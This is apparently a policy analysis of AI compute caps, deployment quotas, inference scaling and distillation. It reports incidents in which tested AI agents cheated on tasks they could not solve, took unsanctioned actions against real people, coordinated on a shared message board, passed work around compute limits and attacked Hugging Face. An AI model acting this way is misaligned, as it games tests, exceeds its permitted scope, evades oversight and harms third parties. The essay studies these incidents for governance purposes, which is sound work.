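Cutting the number of instances from a million to 100,000 lowers the daily chance of at least one failure from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent and the expected number of failures by a factor of ten. If each failure does limited damage, such as a corrupted database or a leaked file, the total damage also falls by a factor of ten. If one failure would be a catastrophe, the cut mostly delays it, raising the average wait for the first failure from one day to ten. Keeping the chance below 10 per cent for a whole year would require fewer than 290 instances, and hardly any service could run on that.

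### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights. They often also have the same operator instructions and surrounding software, and they get similar tasks. A circumstance that makes one copy fail is likely to make others that encounter it fail too.

Suppose instead that failures occur only on one day in a thousand, when something such as a faulty update puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and that one copy in a thousand fails on such a day. The average is still one failure per million instance-days. But with a million instances, the chance of any failure on a given day is now 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, and when failures do occur, about a thousand copies fail at once. A quota of 100,000 instances would reduce the number of copies that fail to about a hundred, but the daily chance of failure would still be 0.1 per cent.

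A developer who finds a fault that the copies share can correct every copy by changing the weights or the instructions. But shared faults also weaken the evidence from testing. Three million instance-days without a failure mean much less if the dangerous situation never came up.

Agents can also affect one another directly. If one finds a way around a restriction, it can tell the others, making the same failure more likely in them. In that case, both the chance of a large incident and its size may depend on the number of agents, but whether they can communicate may matter more than how many there are.

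### The AISI tests: which model ran mattered most

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI compared two such networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use against misuse.

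In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the five remaining models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that kept pursuing the same approach for days. If AISI had done only 12 runs, each with the same 8 per cent chance of an incident, it would still have had a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

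Later experiments tested this more directly by keeping the situation the same and changing the model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restarted models from the same point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 per cent of these replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. This is strong evidence that copies of a model share failures, because an independent one-in-a-million event would almost never happen twice.

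The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI rewrote the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. Mythos 5 also showed this kind of biased reasoning more often than less capable models from the same company. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in separate incidents of its own, which suggests a common cause in the model rather than chance in particular runs.

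More capable models don't always behave worse, though. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs with the newer Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos. A quota on the older model would have needed to cut its use by more than three-fifths to reduce expected incidents by the same amount.

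These rates don't carry over to commercial use, because the filters were off and, in a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. A mistake like that can affect many copies at once. The runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

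### The Hugging Face incident: what a group added

The Hugging Face incident, also in July 2026, is better evidence about the effect of running many agents, because a large group of them did find one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from each other. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board on infrastructure that all the agents shared.

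Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for information about how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

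The 1,200 agents were at most about 6 per cent of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But their failures were not independent, since nearly all the agents that came into contact with one another joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's work on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

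Agents on the board also divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the board, as its computing budget ran low, passed its work to this coordinator, which had a larger budget. A limit on each agent's computing is therefore weak if agents can pass their work to others.

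Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result, which makes no sense for an agent working by itself. This is the best evidence so far that the harm per agent can rise with the number of agents, though the agents never found the general method of cheating they sought. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

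Nobody reran the test with a tenth as many agents, so the effect of a smaller number is unknown. It took only one agent to start the board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. A few thousand agents might well have produced a board too, with a slower start and fewer participants. Activity fell sharply when many runs ended at about the same time on 12 July, but the agents had also found little that helped them, which may have contributed to the drop.

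The type of model also mattered here. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary under the same title, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model that the company calls "highly persistent" and roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model's inclination to join would be easier to judge if the summary also gave the number of agents launched on each.

The main problem with a quota is that the group was so small. With the model assumed earlier, 1,200 instances each writing 50 tokens a second need 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about the full speed of twelve H100s. If the internal model needed ten times as much computation per token, the group would have needed 120 H100s. Any quota large enough for a public service would leave room for thousands of such groups. A limit on how many agents may work together would address the danger more directly, but it would also affect products that people want.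 Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' cooperation, since getting agents to work together is a trend in the industry. Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people can send their agents to coordinate through a shared message board.

### The case for more inference: moving chips from research to customers

One proposal for slowing AI would increase the amount of inference for customers. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, want companies to spend less of their computing power on making AI more capable and more on other things, such as serving customers and safety research. An outside auditor would check the figures that each company disclosed. In an example company described by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the shares change as follows:

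| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean count customer use that feeds back into training as work on capability. By their count, work on capability falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the total. With the same chips, the company would do about 2.5 times as much inference for customers in all (52 per cent instead of 21).

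Larsen and Dean reason that AI progress slows only if companies reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or use their inputs less efficiently. Chips that answer customers' questions contribute little to the next model. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.) They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, and they expect a year's delay to be "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control. They say governments should use the year to agree on a more durable regime, and MIRI's treaty is one of the two they name.

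Larsen and Dean treat most deployment as the harmless use of chips, which is a serious objection to quotas. If the main danger is that companies build superintelligence too soon, a rule that keeps chips busy with customers reduces it, while a quota on total inference may not reduce it at all. Their view is less persuasive about dangers from customers' own use. Other things being equal, 2.5 times as much customer use would mean 2.5 times as much scope for mass persuasion, cyberattacks and job displacement. In their example, the computing power for filters and monitors also nearly triples, which might keep pace with the extra misuse. More filtering and monitoring wouldn't help with job losses, because the work that displaces people is mostly legal and useful.

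### When the two approaches conflict, and when they fit together

The approaches conflict when a quota covers the models that customers want most. Under reallocation, a company with a million H100-equivalents would devote about 520,000 of them to customers. If a quota limited its retained models to 100,000, the other 420,000 would have to be used for smaller models or safety research, or sit idle. The company would lose much of the income that makes reallocation tolerable, and it would have a stronger reason to use the spare chips for forbidden research.

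The limit could depend on the purpose of the work. A government could give each retained model a small allowance for the developer's own research and a larger one for customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a similar option, a cap on the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. A developer could still offer a retained model above that cap to the public, but could not use it for its own AI research.

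A tax could partly replace a quota on copies. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limits on computing power for AI research and a tax on deploying models above a certain level of capability. The essay gives mass unemployment as one reason for slowing down. A tax discourages the least valuable uses first, so it suits cases where each extra copy adds less benefit than the last. But it doesn't guarantee a maximum number of copies, so it gives less protection against a danger that rises steeply with that number.

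It is harder to establish what a model is used for than how much it is used. Some customer use feeds back into training, as in Larsen and Dean's example. A customer may also be another AI developer, whose agents do research that the first company has agreed to reduce. An allowance for customer use would need conditions on what customers do with the model, or the restricted research would move to them.

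The order in which governments introduced the two measures would also matter. After a year of reallocation, many more people and businesses would depend on the retained models, so a quota introduced then would take the service away from more of them than an earlier quota would.

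## Can a model below the cap match a larger one by computing longer?

A training cap rests on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on how much computation was used to train it. But a trained model also gives better answers when it uses more computation on each one, which engineers call inference scaling. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by using more computation per answer, a developer could obey the cap and still offer the abilities it is meant to prevent. A deployment quota wouldn't stop this, because it covers only retained models.

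### How extra computation improves an answer

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, who studies large-scale risks at the University of Oxford, compared training to an employee's years of education, and inference to the time the employee gets for a task. A model that answers at once is like someone who dictates a client's report in a single go. With ten times as many tokens, it can draft the report, criticise it and rearrange it, and show the client only the final version. Reasoning models work in this second way. Ord said that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

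Another method is to run the model many times on the same question and keep the best answer. If attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a programming problem once in a thousand attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving it within a thousand attempts, and a 95 per cent chance within three thousand. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts reaches 63 per cent after a hundred. The weaker model can therefore make up for a tenfold difference in success rate with ten times as much computation.

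Making many attempts works well only if something can pick out the right answer. Automatic tests can do that for a computer program, and proof-checking software can do it for a formal proof. For a business plan, the model has to guess which of its attempts is best, and after a while extra attempts stop helping because it can't tell the good ones from the bad. The attempts also have to differ. Copies of one model share blind spots, so a thousand attempts may all contain the same mistake. More attempts are also useless if the model has no chance of finding the answer.

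Agents combine longer reasoning with repeated attempts. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, using what it learned from each round in the next. Each attempt takes more compute than an independent one would, because the agent has to go back over its earlier work, but the agent wastes fewer attempts.

### The trade-off between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated for Epoch AI how far training compute and compute per answer could replace each other. On a graph of the two, the combinations that produce equally good answers form a roughly L-shaped curve. Around the bend, a model with less training can match one with more by computing longer. Along the arms, adding more of one kind of compute saves almost none of the other.

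The exchange rate depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected roughly the following, relative to the models of 2023:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks and many cheap attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

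Some of the evidence comes from the board game Hex. In tests of programs that look ahead through possible moves, weaker programs could make up for having a tenth of the training by searching about 40 times more. As the programs approached perfect play, extra searching made up for less and less training, and finally for none.

They also used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs for coding contests. When the model could submit only ten programs per problem, using about 28 times more inference compute reduced the training compute needed by a factor of ten, but further inference brought no more gains. With unlimited submissions, the success rate kept rising. The last row of the table comes largely from this case, and Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it because they had extended their fitted curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics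 problems, the gains from extra attempts eventually leveled off.

They thought that combining several methods might save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute, and they didn't expect any combination to save more than a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says that the trade-off works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

### Ord's case against relying on training compute

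*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) applied this trade-off to regulation. Governments use a training compute threshold to pick out the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. Extra inference makes a model more capable without changing its training compute, so a model below the threshold might perform as well as models above it and not be subject to the rules. Ord concluded that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds".

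Ord's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of extra inference has about the same effect as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule gives 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If Ord is right, a model trained under MIRI's cap could use extra inference to match the largest model in the earlier table, at least on some tasks.

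Ord pointed out that many methods hit a plateau, beyond which extra inference doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. He thought companies were doing that research very quickly, since o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But these are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either one could gain from a ten-thousandfold increase.

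Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not be simple, because it depends on how each customer uses the model, whereas training compute is fixed once the developer has finished the model. Ord suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models with post-training that lets them benefit from a lot of inference. That might help a law whose main threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, but MIRI's cap is already 10²⁴ FLOP, so a second threshold at that level would add nothing to it.

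Eight months later, Ord published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It keeps the example of the 10²⁴ model but says only that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds and could undermine them. Ord now writes that governments need not abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training.

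The evidence had hardly changed. In February Ord wrote that ten times more inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training, and in October that it can be worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, which is the same range. He was more worried about stolen weights in October, though. In February he had argued that they would lose value, since the thief would still have to pay for the inference. In October he added that a thief who wants help with only a few tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons, can afford a lot of inference on each, so more models would be good enough for the purpose.

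How much Ord's argument matters depends on what the threshold is for. If a regulator wants to find and examine the most capable models, inference scaling does little to undermine the threshold, because the largest models usually stay ahead when every model computes longer. Ord's milder conclusion therefore fits laws like the EU AI Act. MIRI's cap is meant to keep every new model below a level of capability that might be dangerous, and a model that passes that level by computing longer defeats this purpose even if larger models are better still. Ord's original warning is more accurate for a cap like this.

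### What regulators and researchers propose

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and the UK code of practice for advanced AI. All three use training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny, and none imposes a duty based on inference compute.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that smaller models might reach advanced abilities with more inference. But they expect people downstream of the developer to add it, so they leave it out of a threshold aimed at developers. If a developer uses the same techniques while training a model, they would count that computation as training. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, which published it without adopting its conclusions.

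The reason they give is weak for reasoning models, since the company that trains such a model often also runs it and decides how long it may think. European law can still cover these models, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold and the Act's code of practice, Ord notes, requires developers to take inference compute into account. A training cap alone would have neither safeguard.

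In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a model should count as crossing a training threshold if its extra inference is equivalent to the additional training compute needed to cross it. A regulator would need an agreed way to convert inference into training compute, a figure for normal inference, and data on how much inference people actually used. They expect enforcement to be difficult, especially for mathematics and programming, where very large amounts of inference can still help. Hundreds of models had already been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

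In *The Inference Gap*, presented at ICML 2026, Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi of Inria describes three ways in which rules based on training compute fail to reflect a model's abilities. He argues that models below a threshold can match the best ones, that tests done with a fixed amount of inference don't predict what a model will do with more, and that outside auditors can't see hidden reasoning. His example of a model below a threshold is R1, which DeepSeek trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for o1, its first reasoning model.

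DeepSeek-R1's match with o1 is limited evidence that a model can make up for less training compute by computing longer. Both models reason at length, so the match may be due as much to DeepSeek's efficient training as to inference. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company knows how much it differed from R1's. DeepSeek-R1 also exceeds MIRI's cap, so it doesn't show what a model below that cap can do.

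Caparelli Piochi also argues that the gaps widen when the model is an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to it. His example is a security agent built on a model that scores below the danger threshold in ordinary tests. With tools for running code and searching the web, it can list possible weaknesses, try attacks and look up newly published flaws. He adds that total inference can use far more compute than training. That is plausible for a popular model's total use over its lifetime, but not for a single task. Five hundred calls of 20,000 tokens each make ten million tokens, which take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model assumed earlier, or two millionths of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

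His most useful reform is to test models for dangerous abilities with the most reasoning that customers will be able to buy. The AI researcher Noam Brown made a related case at the same conference. His *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes that evaluators replace a single score with a curve that shows how performance grows with computation. Both ideas would help a government judge a model that its developer runs, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can give it more inference than the testers did.

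### Do the gains flatten out?

MIRI's cap is safer if extra inference soon stops improving a model's performance. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines whether it does. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a MIRI fellowship, and MIRI had an interest in the answer, but the conclusions are his own and he lists the data and method behind each graph.

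Ruiloba Portilla matched test results published by Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He looked mainly at four tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts) and a test of reasoning about long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

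Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, and this held for models released in each half-year period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before the gains ran out. How steeply scores rose with tokens showed no consistent trend. At any number of tokens, models with more training compute did better, so the best results needed many tokens and a lot of training compute.

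This is good evidence that writing more doesn't raise scores forever, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment in which one model got steadily more inference while everything else stayed constant. The models in different bands differ in age, developer and post-training as well as in tokens, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better methods. A curve can also flatten because the test has too few hard questions. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, the method that gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest savings.

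Two OpenAI models provide a cleaner comparison, because the company released them on the same day. By Epoch AI's estimates, gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 4.9 × 10²⁴, so MIRI's cap falls between them. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher on every test at any number of tokens. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens, so giving both more time to reason would widen the gap. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

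The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests. That is reassuring if the dangerous tasks are hard ones, but the evidence is weak because each model's rate of gain comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

### The exchange rate: 1.4 or 1.2?

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires roughly 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to compensate. His figures for GPQA Diamond show a smaller increase. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed around 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude.

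The width of his groups might explain the difference. He sorted the models by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so the two groups may not have differed by exactly a factor of ten. If they differed by only about a factor of seven, the same token counts would give a rate close to 1.4. Both figures agree with the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks, but both depend on one score on one test.

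If the rate is *r*, a model below the cap needs about *Gʳ* times as many tokens to match a model trained with *G* times as much computation. The table shows the result for a new model trained at the cap, assuming the gains don't flatten first. The last column uses the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

| Retained model | Multiple of the cap | *r* = 1.16 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
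| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 5 times | 7 times | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 6 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 14 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| Grok 4 | 500 | 1,300 times | 6,000 times | 250,000 times |

The multiples for Grok 4 are in tokens, and a smaller model generally needs less arithmetic per token. Ord notes that developers usually make a model about three times larger when they increase its training compute tenfold. At that rate, a 500-fold gap in training compute would make Grok 4 about 22 times larger than the model at the cap. The smaller model would then write 1,300 to 6,000 times as many tokens as Grok 4 but need only about 60 to 270 times as many FLOP. Developers don't always scale models this way, so the conversion is rough.

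### What a single answer would cost

Suppose Grok 4 needs 10,000 tokens for a difficult question. At the two lower rates, a model at the cap would need between 13 and 60 million tokens. With 100 billion active parameters, it would use between 2.7 × 10¹⁸ and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take one fully used H100 about 45 minutes to 3.3 hours. At 10 per cent utilisation, the chip would need between 7 and 33 hours. One continuous chain of reasoning at 50 tokens a second would take from three days to two weeks, but parallel attempts could finish much sooner.

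So cost would hardly protect the cap against someone who wants one important answer. If the gains from longer computing continued that far, a small company and many individuals could each afford the chips. The plateau in those gains is the real protection. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combined methods might bridge a gap of 100 to 1,000 times on suitable tasks, so a gap of 500 times is near the edge of what they considered possible. Ruiloba Portilla's results concern gaps of about ten times and don't show that longer reasoning can bridge one of 500.

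The extra computation matters much more for a service with many customers. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s can run about ten million instances of the assumed model. If each had to write 1,300 to 6,000 times as many tokens to do the same work, those chips could match the output of only about 1,700 to 7,500 instances of a model that didn't need the extra tokens. Ord argues more generally that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do 1 per cent as many tasks, so greater reliance on inference means fewer copies at work.

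That protection may weaken over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that although users pay for inference each time, the dollar cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A training cap would slow only the part of this decline that comes from better models.

### What this means for a deployment quota

A quota on retained models does not limit models trained below the cap. Even if it covers every token generated by every copy of Grok 4, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can run for as long as its owner likes. A company that has used up its allowance can therefore move harder work, as well as routine tasks, to a model below the cap. To replace a model only a little above the cap, such as gpt-oss-120B, the table suggests that six to ten times as many tokens might be enough. The company would dislike the expense but could probably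 afford it. For most work that needs a model like Grok 4, switching would be far too expensive even if it were possible. A quota therefore has the most effect on the models furthest above the cap.

Computing longer weakens the cap most for dangers that need only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon, because a user can afford to spend heavily on each. Finding flaws in software may be even easier this way, since an attacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked. Villalobos and Atkinson mention hacking as a possible example of a task whose results are easy to check. Mass persuasion and job displacement depend on volume, so a thousandfold increase in the cost of each task would make computing longer useless for them.

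Extra inference also makes retained models stronger, and a quota does help here. By Ord's rule, 100 times more inference on a task is equivalent to about 25 times more training. For Grok 4, that would be equivalent to more than 10²⁸ FLOP of training, if the gains continued that far. Nobody has trained a model that large, so testers would have little idea what to expect. Under a quota of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, an operator who used 100 times the usual computation on every task could run the equivalent of 100,000 ordinary instances of the assumed model instead of ten million. The operator would have to choose between many ordinary tasks and fewer tasks with much more computation each.

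A quota on total use still allows a lot of computation on one task. An operator who devoted the entire 10²⁰ FLOP/s to a single problem for a day would spend 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on it, more than eight times what MIRI's cap allows for training a new model. A limit on computation per task would restrict this much more directly. It could be far lower than the total quota, since almost all ordinary requests need only a tiny fraction of that amount, and under Aguirre's definition it would also count the computation used by an agent's helpers. A customer could try to get around the limit by splitting a problem between accounts, which is easy for a thousand independent attempts but harder for one long chain of reasoning.

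Extending the limit to models below the cap would make it harder to match a larger model by computing longer, but only where a company runs the model for its customers. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running publicly downloadable weights at full speed, could produce the example's 13 to 60 million tokens in about 3 to 13 minutes.

The remaining option is to leave a margin when setting the cap. Ruiloba Portilla recommends that thresholds allow for the jump in ability that inference can produce. If computing longer improves performance on the tasks that matter as much as ten times more training does, a government that wants no new model to perform above the 10²⁴ level would need a cap of about 10²³ FLOP. That would put more existing models above the cap, including gpt-oss-20b, which would become a retained model. A quota on it would be hard to enforce because OpenAI has already published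 its weights.

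## Can a model already in service be used to train a stronger one?

A developer who relies on inference scaling must repeat the extra computation for every answer. The developer could instead save the better answers and train a model on them, so that the model gives similar answers without the extra computation. In this way, a retained model could weaken a training cap without any training run above it. It could also do so by helping its developer research training methods that get more out of the permitted computation.

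### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests from customers. The teacher answers each one, usually with its reasoning written out, and the developer throws away the answers that are wrong or badly written. The student then trains on the rest by predicting the next token, as in pre-training. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, which gives the student more to learn from than the text alone.

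Training the student can take far less computation than training the teacher did, because the student learns from text that is mostly correct and to the point. Under MIRI's cap, a developer could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student on answers from Grok 4. The student would probably be weaker than Grok 4, but stronger than a model trained with the same computation on ordinary web pages.

The AI Futures Project thinks distillation already works well between companies. It puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, and attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of borrowed algorithms.

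### Amplify, distil, repeat

Plain distillation rarely makes a student stronger than its teacher, but Ord described a loop that might, called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer first amplifies a model by giving it much more inference than usual, which improves its answers. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of the same quality without the extra inference. With extra inference, the new model gives even better answers, and the developer trains the next model on those.

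DeepMind used such a loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started with a network of random weights that took in a position and estimated the moves a skilled player would probably choose and the chance that the player to move would win. DeepMind then used the network to guide a search through possible moves, calling it thousands of times. The search made the play much better but took much more computation. Two copies with search played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games, then used the improved network to guide the next round.

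After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to nil. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this took about 1,160 rounds, averaging about 50 minutes each. The program's final rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network's rating was 3,055. So the loop had put professional-level play into the weights, but search during the game still added more than 2,000 rating points.

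Go suits the method because its rules decide who won, so the training data always contains the true result. Mathematics and programming suit it nearly as well, since a developer can check a proof or run a program. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them heavily, and keeping the most original, insightful and accurate ones. But if a model judges the essays, its mistakes pass into the student's training data.

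Ord thinks it is not at all clear that the loop will work for language models. The gains may flatten early, each round may need a larger model or take too long, and the engineering may take years. The loop might also work only in mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had not seen any company use the method successfully on a language model. Reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would amount to one round. xAI used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, but Ord saw little improvement from it. He suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, is extremely inefficient at this scale.

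A simpler use of the same idea is to have a strong model write large amounts of text for pre-training a bigger one. Ord considers this less interesting for governance because it mainly lets training runs resume their earlier growth, and a cap would forbid those runs anyway. The loop is a greater problem for a cap because the student can be the same size as its teacher. A company could also run the loop internally without outsiders noticing. Ord points out that data generation during training counts towards the EU's threshold, but the Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market.

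### The indirect evidence

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that companies can run the loop. The teacher has to write so much text that the loop is affordable only if inference is cheap, so he examined two trends that affect its cost.

One is the size of models. The Chinchilla scaling laws, named after a DeepMind model, give the best way to split a training budget between a larger model and more training text. Ruiloba Portilla compared the number of active parameters in published models with this optimum. Relative to the optimum, models shrank by about 42 per cent a year, halving every 15 months, and developers trained them on correspondingly more text. A company that plans a great deal of inference would make this choice, but so would one that only wanted to serve customers cheaply, which makes the trend weak evidence of a loop. The shrinking also has a limit, which one estimate he cites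 puts at about 30 per cent of the optimum. At this rate, a model starting at the optimum would reach that limit in a little over two years.

The other trend is falling prices. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tokens each model uses on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests combined into one score. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied those tokens by the model's price and tracked the cheapest model to reach each score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. If that held for training data, a dataset that cost $100,000 to generate would cost about $1,400 a year later.

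The factor of 73 is very uncertain. When he gave more weight to the scores with the most precise trends, the yearly factor was about 32,000, mostly because o1 was so expensive. Leaving out the affected score brought it down to 27. All three are well above the factor of five to ten in *The Price of Progress*, which used different tests. The owner of a retained model would benefit only from the part of the fall in price that comes from better chips and software.

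Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but that he can't tell from his data whether anyone is running it. Direct evidence would have to come from a developer's records, showing that it trained each model on the amplified answers of the one before and that each new model did better without extra inference. The gain would have to continue for several rounds and extend to tasks unlike those in the training data. The developer would also need to compare against a model of the same size that had the same amount of training on other text, because extra training alone might explain the gain. Independent researchers could run a small version of this test on a model with published weights. If the loop failed in that test, the result would be only moderately reassuring, since a large company has more chips and better ways to check answers.

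### How many tokens would a student need?

A usage quota limits how much text the teacher model can generate, so it could stop distillation only if the student model needed a large share of the teacher's output. Dean's rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so each limit in MIRI's draft implies a maximum number of tokens that a student can train on.

The table shows this calculation for a student with 100 billion active parameters. The teacher is the same size and runs under a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in rated chip speed, with the chips busy 10 per cent of the time, so it generates 4.3 trillion tokens a day. The last column assumes the developer generates a hundred answers for each one it keeps.

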